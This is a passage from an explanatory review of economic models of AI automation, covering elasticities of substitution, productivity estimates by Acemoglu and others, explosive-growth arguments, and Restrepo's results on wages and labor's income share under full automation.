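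In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a whole economy of such firms can behave like a Cobb-Douglas function, with an elasticity of one. This requires firms' productivities to follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few firms are far more productive than the rest. David Levhari showed in 1968 that other distributions give other elasticities.

Oberfield and Raval's formula implies that if American plants had been unable to substitute between capital and labor at all in 1987, the differences among them would still have produced an industry elasticity of about 0.3. This is too small to make US manufacturing look like Cobb-Douglas, but it is a large part of the total elasticity.

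*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI. In its model, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps. AI can do several consecutive steps as a chain, and a person then checks only the final result. Firms choose how to organize the work before they learn how well they can use AI, and those that use it badly do not produce. When the wage for checking AI output falls, more firms are profitable, so the economy uses more checking labor relative to capital, even though each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions.

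The combined output of these firms can be a CES function of manual labor, labor that checks AI, and capital. Demirer and colleagues assume that the elasticity is below one and then work out what distribution of firms would produce it. In their economy, capital is fixed and manual labor is a constant fraction of output, so the function describes only a narrow set of input combinations. They show that a CES economy can consist of firms with rigid workflows, but they do not estimate ε or σ.

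Because an economy's elasticity depends partly on its mix of firms, AI could change ε without changing σ. If some plants became almost fully automated while their competitors still relied on people, χ would rise. With the other terms at their 1987 values, an industry's elasticity would exceed one if χ rose above about 0.23. Much of the substitution would then come from customers switching to the automated plants. Oberfield and Raval calculate that even a χ of 0.2 would require plants to differ far more than they do now, so past estimates of ε come from an economy without this kind of competition.

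### Growth predictions that need σ

Most of the evidence suggests that ε is below one, except for Jerbashian's results and the estimates from 2014. If ε is below one, accumulating more of today's kinds of capital cannot sustain growth in output per person. It also raises labor's share of income, so the decline in that share must have another cause. None of these conclusions requires a separate estimate of σ.

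Predictions about an economy that keeps automating require a value of σ. The next table treats each estimate of ε as the highest possible value of σ. The ceiling assumes that capital starts with a third of income and that ε stays constant. The last two columns assume, as before, that each year firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks, people save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out.

| Estimate of ε | Ceiling on output from more capital alone | Highest long-run growth | Lowest long-run labor share |
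|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Gechert and colleagues, with better methods) | 1.2 times the starting level | 1.4% | 93% |
| 0.5 (Gechert and colleagues, corrected only for selective publication) | 1.5 times | 2% | 65% |
| 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval, top of their range) | 2.6 times | 3.3% | 31% |
| 0.92 (Autor and Kausik, United States) | 106 times | 12.5% | 1% |

Every row is inconsistent with Cobb-Douglas, but in the last one growth can far exceed anything in the historical record and labor receives almost no income. An ε below one is therefore not enough to predict that bottlenecks will keep growth slow. Jones and Tonetti assume, rather than measure, a σ of 0.3, which is within the range the evidence permits and is reasonable if ε is between 0.3 and 0.7.

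The ceilings in the table also apply the estimates far outside the conditions in which they were made. Oberfield and Raval compared towns with different wages, not economies with a hundred times more capital per worker, and they define their elasticity only for small changes. Coey adds that AI may alter relationships that held for the past forty years. In Trammell and Korinek's model of robots, for instance, capital and labor become perfect substitutes once capital per worker passes a threshold. Estimates from an economy below the threshold would not show this change.

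Estimating σ directly would require data on individual tasks. When one step in a firm's work becomes much cheaper, for example because AI can write the first draft of a report, economists would need to observe how much more of that step the firm uses relative to the others. If the step's share of costs falls even after allowing for new uses, σ is below one for those tasks.

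## How the extent and speed of automation change the bottleneck result

Economists can predict the effect of a small improvement in technology without knowing σ. In 1978 Charles Hulten proved that, in a competitive economy, the percentage gain in output equals the affected share of costs times the percentage saving in those costs. If a task accounts for 5% of costs and becomes 1% cheaper, output rises by 0.05%, whether tasks are complements or substitutes.

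The theorem holds because competing firms have already arranged their work so that an extra hour of labor adds the same value in every task. The saving frees 0.05% of the economy's resources, which are worth the same wherever firms use them next. Firms may also change their mix of tasks, by an amount that depends on σ, but they had already chosen the cheapest mix, so a small change gains them almost nothing.

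### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses a version of this theorem to estimate how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given quantity of labor and capital, in the United States over ten years. Ratings of individual tasks imply that AI could affect 20% of US work, weighted by wages. A study of computer vision suggests that firms could profitably use AI for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all tasks. In two experiments, on customer service and professional writing, generative AI saved an average of 27% of labor costs, which Acemoglu converts into 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

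Output would rise slightly more, by 0.93 to 1.16%, because higher productivity leads firms to invest. If investment responded as it did to earlier automation, the upper bound would be about 1.56%, but people would have to give up some consumption to pay for the extra capital. By comparison, Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7%.

Acemoglu thinks his figures may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success. He estimates that at most 73% of the exposed tasks are of this kind and assumes that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest, which lowers the productivity gain to 0.53%. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he gives the example of physicians, who could use AI for diagnosis only if it became much more reliable.

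The choice of production function hardly affects this estimate. With the same inputs in a CES function, and workers free to move between tasks, the gain is 0.68% if σ is 0.3 and 0.77% if σ is 2.

Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The same formula gives that result if the share of tasks affected times the cost saving is about 7%, for example if AI affects a quarter of all tasks and cuts their cost by 28%. Even then, the gain over the decade would be 7.8% at σ = 0.3 and 9.7% at σ = 2, so the tenfold disagreement is about the data, not the functional form.

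Acemoglu's data describe early tools, and the 23% figure comes from one kind of AI. Trammell and Korinek cite measurements by the research organization METR in which the length of tasks AI can handle doubled about every seven months. Both the affected share and the saving have therefore probably grown since the experiments. Acemoglu also leaves out improvements in machines that already do a task, most effects of new tasks, and faster scientific progress, which he judged unlikely to matter much within ten years.

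### Large improvements

*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, as summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), makes a different case for modest growth. It accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly but argues that bottlenecks will hold growth back. This requires σ to be below one, whereas Acemoglu's estimate does not.

A large improvement is equivalent to a series of small ones. Hulten's theorem applies to each, but the improved tasks' share of costs changes with every step. If tasks are complements, that share shrinks, so each further improvement adds less to output. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 how to extend the theorem to large changes by accounting for these shifts in cost share.

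The next table shows how much output rises when tasks that initially account for a third of costs become more productive, while the quantity of work on all other tasks stays the same.

| The tasks become | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more productive | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Twice as productive | 14% | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 10 times as productive | 19% | 43% | 115% | 196% |
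| Infinitely productive | 19% | 50% | Infinite | Infinite |
| Their share of costs after a tenfold improvement | 0.2% | 5% | 33% | 61% |

At σ = 0.3, a tenfold improvement already achieves almost the whole possible gain.

### Tasks that become infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti derive the limit in the table's fourth row. Suppose the improved tasks account for a share s of costs. In a CES function, Y^ρ is a sum of one term for these tasks and one for all the others, with ρ = (σ−1)/σ. Under competition, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of costs, so

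Y^ρ = s·Y^ρ + (1−s)·Y^ρ.

When σ is below one, ρ is negative. The term for the improved tasks therefore shrinks to zero as their output becomes infinite, and only the other term remains:

(new Y)^ρ = (1−s)·Y^ρ.

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

new Y / Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With s at 2%, this formula gives the earlier gain of 0.9% from unlimited software at σ = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labor receives about two-thirds of output, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they give 18%), 50% at σ = 0.5 and 238% at σ = 0.75. The gain would be infinite at σ = 1.

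These gains are one-off and assume that no further tasks become automated. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for 90% of costs, output would rise 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3, or 7.2-fold if those tasks accounted for 99%. This is why *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that a large acceleration requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

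### A hundredfold increase despite complementarity

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use nearly the same production function and reach a very different conclusion. They assume that automation provides practically unlimited output of most tasks and leaves a fraction f to be done as before. All the labor and other inputs in the economy then move to those remaining tasks, each of which receives 1/f times as much as before. Output rises by a factor of

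(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

If f is 10% and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous maximum by 30% in a year. A 100-fold increase takes about 17.5 years at that rate, so growth would be explosive on average if automation took less time. The explosive growth would be temporary, because the increase happens only once.

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula differs from Jones and Tonetti's by a factor of 1/f. Jones and Tonetti hold everything else constant, so people whose tasks become infinitely productive do no other work. Erdil and Besiroglu move those people to the tasks that still limit output. The table shows the factor by which output rises under each assumption.

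| Share of tasks with unlimited output | Freed inputs stay idle, σ = 0.3 | Freed inputs stay idle, σ = 0.5 | Freed inputs move, σ = 0.3 | Freed inputs move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Jones and Tonetti's factor for cognitive work is 1.19, while Erdil and Besiroglu's example gives 100. The largest difference between them is the extent of automation. If σ is 0.5 and freed inputs move to other tasks, raising the automated share from one-third to 90% increases the factor from 2.25 to 100. With one-third of tasks automated, the factor is at most 2.25 whatever the assumptions about σ and the movement of freed inputs. With 90% automated, it ranges from 2.7 to 100 depending on those assumptions.

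Whether people can move depends partly on how quickly automation happens. Over several decades, many could train for the remaining work, or young people could choose it, but few accountants could become electricians within five years. Explosive growth requires rapid automation, which is when moving everyone to new work is hardest. But it does not strictly require people to move. At σ = 0.5, output would still rise tenfold if the freed inputs stayed idle, which would take about nine years at 30% annual growth.

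Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for the elasticity σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates for capital and labor. If each task is done by either a person or a machine, such estimates are at best an upper bound on σ. This weakens their result but doesn't overturn it, because a σ of 0.3 would still allow a 27-fold increase.

The assumption of unlimited output becomes a serious problem at the top of Erdil and Besiroglu's range. At σ = 0.87, their formula implies that automating 90% of tasks would raise output about 49 million-fold. They acknowledge that the approximation exaggerates the gain when σ is close to one. If AI added nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run at most perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far too few for a large increase in every task.

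They also have no good evidence on f. If people kept a quarter of tasks instead of a tenth, the increase would be 16-fold at σ = 0.5 and 7-fold at σ = 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than their other two, which concern AI that can replace workers in general.

One of those arguments treats AI systems as workers that investors can build. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of workers and capital, with an exponent of 0.7 on workers, and technology does not improve. Because investors can expand both inputs together, neither becomes a bottleneck. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI system that does one person's work is below

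$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7).

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this cost at $15,000, from the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. At that cost, explosive growth requires people to save about 20% of output, an ordinary rate. But if the brain performs ten times as much computation, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. With hardware prices halving every 2.5 years, the cost would fall back to $15,000 in about eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and assumes that demand for AI does not push up hardware prices.

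### GATE and displaced workers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation model that lets users assume either perfect reallocation, in which workers whose tasks are automated move smoothly to the remaining ones, or complete displacement, in which they leave the workforce permanently. Users also set how strongly tasks complement each other, so the model does not estimate σ.

GATE connects investment in AI to growth in three steps. First, spending on chips, data centers and research increases the amount of available computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More computation then lets AI do more tasks and provides more "digital workers" for the tasks it already does. Finally, the economy combines automated and human work with other capital to produce output, and reinvests part of that output in AI.

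As the table above implies, changing σ from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the maximum gain much more at 90% automation than at one-third. The assumption about displaced workers also matters more as more tasks are automated, because it changes the result by a factor of 1/(1−b) when output of the automated tasks is unlimited.

GATE adds limits that the simple formulas leave out. Expanding the capital stock quickly costs more than expanding it slowly, and users can include land or natural resources as an input that nobody can produce. But it omits the coordination problems of real markets, because a single planner makes the investment decisions to maximize the value of consumption. The model also holds the set of tasks and all non-AI technology fixed.

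Trammell and Korinek report that the calibrated GATE model predicts nearly complete automation of research and development within several years, followed by rapid growth, though they describe parts of the calibration as speculative. Because complementarity is an input to the model, this prediction depends on the chosen σ and is not evidence that bottlenecks are weak.

### The race between automation and capital

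The calculations so far assume that machines can do as much of any automated task as needed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens when capital is limited and automation proceeds to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can.

The model divides work into very small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing advances, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. A new job adds no tasks because it only recombines existing ones. For instance, writing prompts for an AI system consists of defining a goal, writing, reading and judging the result.

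As in Aghion and colleagues' model, people earn more than machines only while each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labor. Labor loses this scarcity when

K/b = L/(1−b), or equivalently b = K/(K+L).

With 10 machines per worker, that happens when machines can do 91% of tasks. Beyond this point, some people work on tasks that machines can also do, so one more worker adds exactly as much output as one more machine. The threshold does not depend on σ, so even if tasks are very strong complements, people stop being scarce once there are enough of them to do the tasks that only they can do.

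If capital is fixed, automation first raises the wage and then lowers it, because the displacement effect eventually outweighs the productivity effect. The table below applies the model to the earlier economy with 100 machines and one worker.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share at which the wage peaks | 95% | 90% | 72% |
| Wage at the peak | 45 | 31 | 14 |
| Wage when labor loses its scarcity, at b = 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

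With stronger complementarity, wages peak later and higher, but then fall further and faster. In Korinek and Suh's example, with 10 machines per worker and σ at 0.2, the wage falls by about 85% as the automated share rises from 83% to 91%. High and rising wages therefore don't mean that the peak is far away.

Capital accumulation counteracts the fall in wages, because more machines make people scarce again. Suppose the share of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year, as in Aghion and colleagues' simplest path. Labor per remaining task then grows at that rate. If capital grows more slowly than that, the wage eventually collapses to the return on a machine. If capital grows faster, people remain scarce and wages can rise forever.

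In Korinek and Suh's calibration, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run. The table shows the long-run wage growth that their formulas imply.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 10% | 16% |
| 12% | 17% | 12% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 0, after a collapse | 0, after a collapse | 0, after a collapse |

When automation is slow, its pace limits growth, so faster automation raises wage growth, and labor keeps a constant share of income. Above a certain speed, the supply of capital limits growth instead, and further automation slows wage growth. At σ = 0.5, this change comes when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Korinek and Suh state that labor's share of income approaches one above that speed, but the growth rates in their paper imply that it approaches zero, because wages grow more slowly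 than output.

The elasticity affects how fast wages grow but not the speed of automation at which they collapse. That speed depends on how fast people accumulate capital, and the calibrated value of 18% a year is optimistic because it requires people to save 56% of output in the long run. In this calibration, each machine produces half a unit of output a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. Once automation was complete, the 20% saving rate of the earlier examples would therefore only cover replacements, and capital would not grow. At a 30% saving rate, capital would grow by 5% a year, so wages would collapse if more than 5% of the remaining tasks were automated each year.

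### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths of automation with σ set to 0.5. At the start, machines do 61% of tasks and labor receives 66% of income.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth eventually reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
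| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | The same, but sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, followed by slow automation of a long tail of tasks | Capital catches up after the burst | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The dates in the AGI scenarios come from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 prediction that AGI would take 5 to 20 years. The simulations therefore show how full automation at those dates would affect growth and wages in this model, but they do not test whether full automation is near.

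Once machines can do every task, wages fall no matter how much people save, because additional capital no longer makes labor scarce. In the bout-of-automation scenario, machines still cannot do some tasks, so wages eventually recover, but only after enough capital has accumulated. Workers can therefore be hurt by a rapid transition even if bottlenecks protect them in the long run.

A fixed natural resource worsens the outcome for workers. Korinek and Suh add one with a Cobb-Douglas exponent of 0.1 to the scenario in which firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages then peak after about ten years, and labor loses its scarcity after 25 years, although many tasks still require people. The resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation always eventually outpaces capital accumulation. This version holds general technology constant, and steady technological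 improvement would let capital keep growing.

Korinek and Suh also consider ways to keep labor scarce. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, wages can keep growing even after machines can do everything. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but it means giving up a growing fraction of output. When workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns ever more while most workers' pay falls, which the average wage doesn't show.

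### What a worker earns after full automation

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage is 1.40 units of output at first and 0.5 after full automation, a fall of 64%. Trammell and Korinek agree that wages should rise initially, because further automation currently acts like labor-augmenting technology, but they argue that economists cannot infer the final wage from present data.

After full automation, a worker earns as much as the capital that would do the same work. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of labor and one unit of capital do equal amounts of any automated task. But from present data, economists can measure only the combined effect of how productive people are and how important their tasks are. They can raise one of these in the formula and adjust the other to keep today's output and wages the same, but this changes the predicted wage after full automation.

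Trammell and Korinek write the contribution of labor as a₁·(a₂·B·L)^ρ, where B is labor-augmenting technology. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so doubling both a₁ and a₂ leaves this term unchanged. But once people and machines are perfect substitutes, the same doubling makes the wage, a₁·a₂·B, four times as high. A fourfold difference would turn Korinek and Suh's 64% fall into a 43% rise. To know which outcome to expect, economists would need to know how much capital it will take to replace a worker in the tasks that only people can do today.

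## A general task model of full automation

In the models so far, economists choose a value of σ, and that value determines much of the result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives long-run results that hold under almost any rule for combining tasks, so he doesn't need to choose one. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every task people can do.

### The assumptions

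Restrepo's economy has a long but finite list of tasks. The amount of each task that gets done is

X = L + Q/c,

where L is human work on the task, Q is the computing power used for it, and c is the computing power needed to match one unit of human work. The cost c differs between tasks and is infinite if computers cannot do the task at all. Each worker has one skill, which covers some tasks and not others.

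A production function F turns the amount of each task into output. More of any task must raise output, and F must be smooth, without jumps or kinks. It must also have constant returns to scale and be concave, which rules out increasing returns to any one task. Cobb-Douglas satisfies these conditions, as does CES with any elasticity above zero.

Restrepo then makes two assumptions about technology. First, he assumes the economy develops AGI, which in this model means that c becomes finite for every task by some date and settles at a constant level above zero. Second, he assumes total computing power is finite at every date but grows without limit. These assumptions cover physical work because computing power here includes energy and computers can control machinery. Computing power is the only kind of capital in the model.

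AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate everything, but not necessarily worthwhile. Restrepo argues that even an AI therapist might make up for not being human by knowing the patient perfectly and always being available. This could take enormous computing power, so he gives such work a high but finite c.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task or its marginal product. The economy must either keep expanding such a task or pay ever more for it. A task is supplementary if output can grow without limit while the task's amount and marginal product both stay bounded. His possible examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer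 support and academic economics.

This definition of a bottleneck is broader than that of a weak link, which limits output however abundant the other tasks become. In a CES function, a task's marginal product is proportional to (Y/X)^(1/σ), where Y is output and X is the quantity of the task. If Y grows without limit and X does not, the marginal product also grows without limit at any finite σ. Every task in a Cobb-Douglas or ordinary CES function is therefore bottleneck work, even at σ = 2, where no task puts a ceiling on output. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast on the paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a reading in which supplementary work begins at an elasticity above one, but under Restrepo's definition, only perfect substitutes are supplementary within the CES family.

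Other functions do allow for supplementary work. One example is

output = food + (food × music)/(food + music).

If music stays at one unit while food increases from 9 units to 99, the marginal product of music rises from 0.81 to 0.98, but it can never exceed one. Music is therefore supplementary. Food is a bottleneck because output can never exceed twice the amount of food.

### Which work computers take over

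Restrepo's first result is that computers eventually do all bottleneck work. If the economy spread its computing power evenly over all tasks, output would grow at least in proportion to computing power, so output can grow without limit. If only people did one of the bottleneck tasks, that task's marginal product would have to rise without limit, because the workforce is finite. Computing power does not become more valuable in its other uses as it grows, so at some point moving some of it to that task would raise output.

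This is compatible with comparative advantage, although that principle suggests that computers and people should each specialize. *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo's slides on the paper, gives the example of computers that bake bread while people make wine. As computing power grows, the economy would have more and more bread but the same amount of wine, so computers would eventually have to make wine too, though people could still work alongside them.

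The second result is that some supplementary work may be left entirely to people. Suppose a unit of music takes three times as much computing power as a unit of food. Producing music by computer would then mean giving up about three units of output to gain at most one, so nobody would do it, however much computing power existed.

### Output as a sum

The third result is that output becomes linear in computing power and labor. Once computers do part of every task, a worker who does one unit of a task frees c units of computing power for use elsewhere. People's work is then equivalent to extra computing power, and with constant returns output is proportional to the total:

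Y = a × (Q + computing power needed to replace all workers).

Here Q is the economy's total computing power and a is the output from one more unit of it. Each worker does the task, among those they can do, that would take the most computing power to automate. Any supplementary work that people keep adds a separate term that does not grow with Q.

This is the same formula as a CES function with perfect substitution. Earlier models assumed perfect substitution between capital and labor, but here it follows from full automation, whatever function combined the tasks originally. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. Benzell and Fradkin note that the growth rate therefore depends on how much of that output people save and reinvest in computers.

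The production function still affects how the economy gets there. Suppose the economy has two equally important tasks, writing and nursing, and every worker can do both. Matching one unit of human work takes 1 unit of computing power in writing and 100 in nursing. Without computers, each worker produces half a unit of output. As computing power accumulates, computers first take over writing and later start nursing.

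| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per worker when computers start nursing | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Labor share at that point | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| Long-run wage (0.5 without computers) | 1.7 | 5 | 25 |
| Labor share with 1 million units of computing power per worker | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Computers start doing nursing work soonest when tasks are strong complements, because a shortage of nursing then does the most harm. The labor share ends up the same in every column, but the highest long-run wage is fifteen times the lowest.

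### Wages and the labor share

The fourth result is that a worker who does the same tasks as computers earns a × c, the value of the computing power that could replace them. This wage is above zero because computing power is always scarce and has other uses. Supplementary work that firms have not automated pays less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise firms would do so. Such work can therefore provide stable jobs, but not pay that keeps rising forever.

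The fifth result follows directly. Wages have a ceiling while output does not, so labor's share of income falls to zero. Its share can be no larger than

(computing power needed to replace all workers) / (that amount + Q).

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that all the world's computers perform about 10^21, and that they could one day perform 10^54. By these estimates, eight billion brains now do between 80,000 and 8 million times as much computation as all computers. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, computing power would have to grow by that factor before the upper limit on labor's share fell to one-half. Benzell expects labor's share to fall greatly within a century of AGI but sees less than a 10% chance that it would be below 1% by then.

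### Whether workers gain

Restrepo also shows that total wages never fall below what people would earn in an economy without computing power. If they did, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce more there than the rest of the economy lost when they left. That would raise total output, which is impossible if competition already maximizes it.

This guarantee is weak because the baseline is an economy with no machines. In the earlier example with 100 machines, one worker and σ at 0.5, automation raises the wage from 1 to 31 and then returns it to 1. The wage never falls below the guaranteed level, yet the worker loses 97% of the peak wage. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same objection, that moving from today's partial automation to full automation could leave workers worse off. They add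 that the owners of AI could gain enough political power that workers no longer receive their marginal product.

The blog post *Wages under superintelligence* argues that AI could bid up the price of capital until people had to work without any. Restrepo's guarantee does not rule this out, because his economy without computing power has no other capital either. Wages could fall even lower if the zone without AGI had to compete for land or other fixed resources. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

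### Two kinds of transition

The path of wages depends on whether computing power or technology limits automation. Restrepo analyzes both cases for an economy in which all work is bottleneck work and more computing power in some tasks raises the value of labor in others.

If computing power limits automation, firms know how to automate a task before it is worth doing so. They start with the tasks that take the least computing power. While workers are leaving a newly automated task, their wage falls gradually with the price of computing power. Once they have all left, the wage rises until firms automate the next task. Total wages never fall. In the writing and nursing economy with σ at one, the wage stays at 0.5 until there is one unit of computing power per worker, then climbs to 5 by the time there are 100 units, and remains there.

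If technology is what limits automation, computing power is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as it becomes possible. Wages can then jump up or down. They always drop when the last task within a skill becomes automatable, because until then workers earned a premium for a skill that nothing could replace. Suppose the same economy already has 10,000 units of computing power per worker when nursing becomes automatable. The wage immediately falls from 50 to 5, while output rises fivefold. Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios contain a similar wage collapse.

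Thompson and colleagues expect computing power to be the limit for some tasks and technology for others. They cite the computer vision study that Acemoglu used. It estimates that people would remain cheaper than machines at some automatable tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Automated research

In an extension, Restrepo lets computers do research too. The level of technology, Z, then multiplies output and grows at the rate

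Z^(−β) × (amount of research),

where β is positive and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If only people can do research, long-run progress depends on population growth. If computers can do all of it and computing power grows at a rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g × (1 + 1/β). With g at 20% and β at 3, that means growth of 6.7% in technology and 26.7% in output, even if the population shrinks.

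The economy has to divide its computing power between research and production. In this example, the best long-run division gives 23% to research if people discount future utility at 2% a year and their preference for steady consumption, η, is one. If technology starts below the level that the available research resources could support, research should get a larger share at first.

Automated research therefore raises the growth rate in this model without making growth explode. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so higher output does not lead to more computers. The model cannot show whether that feedback would make growth explode.

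### Essential work that computers can never do

The results change if c stays infinite for even one bottleneck task. The table compares the writing and nursing economy under full automation with the same economy when nursing can never be automated.

| | Full automation, any σ | No automated nursing, σ = 0.5 | No automated nursing, σ = 1 | No automated nursing, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run output | Grows as fast as computing power | Approaches a ceiling of 2 per worker | Grows half as fast as computing power | Grows as fast as computing power |
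| Long-run wage | Constant | Approaches 2 | Grows half as fast as computing power | Grows half as fast as computing power |
| Labor share | Falls to zero | Rises to 100% | Stays at 50% | Falls to zero |

Without full automation, the elasticity of substitution again determines the outcome. CES models with σ below one predict a ceiling on output and a rising labor share, while Cobb-Douglas predicts a constant labor share. All these predictions depend on people keeping some essential tasks. At σ = 2, labor's share disappears with or without full automation, but wages level off only under full automation.

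Steady growth with a stable labor share, as in Aghion and colleagues' simplest path, also requires that automation never finish. In Restrepo's model, the list of tasks is finite and each task becomes automatable by some date, so automation does finish. New tasks for people, which stabilize the labor share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, would prevent this only if computers could never do them.

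Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, suggests that physical work might be such an exception. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, often require far more computation from machines than mathematics or logic. Bara shows that if computers can never do an essential kind of physical work, labor keeps a constant share of income under Cobb-Douglas. But the paradox implies that physical work requires a large, finite amount of computation, which only delays automation. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Computers then take over physical work 81 years after cognitive work, and the labor share falls to zero.

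Work that computers can't do matters only if it is a bottleneck. If computers could never make music in the economy of food and music, output would still grow with computing power, musicians' pay would have a ceiling, and labor's share would vanish. Thompson and colleagues therefore propose a less demanding definition of AGI, under which computers need to do only enough tasks for output to grow without limit. They give a production function in which every task is supplementary, so expanding any single task is enough.

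### If computing power stops growing

Restrepo's results also fail if computing power reaches a limit. Output then stops growing, and labor keeps a positive share of income that depends on σ. If computing power in the writing and nursing economy stopped growing at 50 units per worker, the labor share would be 67% at σ = 0.5, 50% at σ = 1 and 12% at σ = 2.

Thompson and colleagues give several reasons to expect slower growth in computing power. The annual improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and chip components are approaching the size of atoms. Specialized AI chips have improved for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate, though they have theoretical limits too. From 2014 to 2023, they improved language model training as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

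Computing power could keep growing even if progress in chips slowed, because people could build more chips of the same kind. In the long run of Restrepo's model, output is proportional to computing power, so saving alone could sustain growth if each computer produced enough to replace itself and help pay for another. Growth would stop permanently only if people saved too little to keep adding computers, or if computers could not overcome a shortage of energy, materials or some other input.

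Thompson and colleagues also argue that some abilities improve only slightly with far more computing power. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules. The best AI system then scored 16%, while people averaged 62%. Later AI systems have scored far higher, so the example no longer supports their argument.

### Demand for human-made services

Customers may want a person to do some work even if a machine could do it equally well, and for such work c is infinite. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Philip Trammell calls the goods this work produces "human-intrinsic" and gives the example of a concert, which by definition employs human performers. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about athletes, since people pay partly to see their struggle and achievement.

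Restrepo replies in his slides that human performers compete with AI-generated entertainment, so their work is unlikely to be a bottleneck. He also argues that even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, only a few people would earn growing wages from it. His first point is a guess about future tastes. The second is about how wages are distributed among workers, and a few performers with enormous incomes could still keep labor's total share above zero.

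The assumption of constant returns also rules out one way labor could keep its share of income. Restrepo's function covers what consumers value as well as what firms produce, so it implies that if incomes double and prices stay the same, people buy twice as much of everything. Ray and Mookherjee also include long-run demand of this kind among their conditions for a vanishing labor share. But as people get richer, they spend a larger fraction of their income on some things, such as health care and education. If human-made services are among these luxuries, spending could shift towards them.

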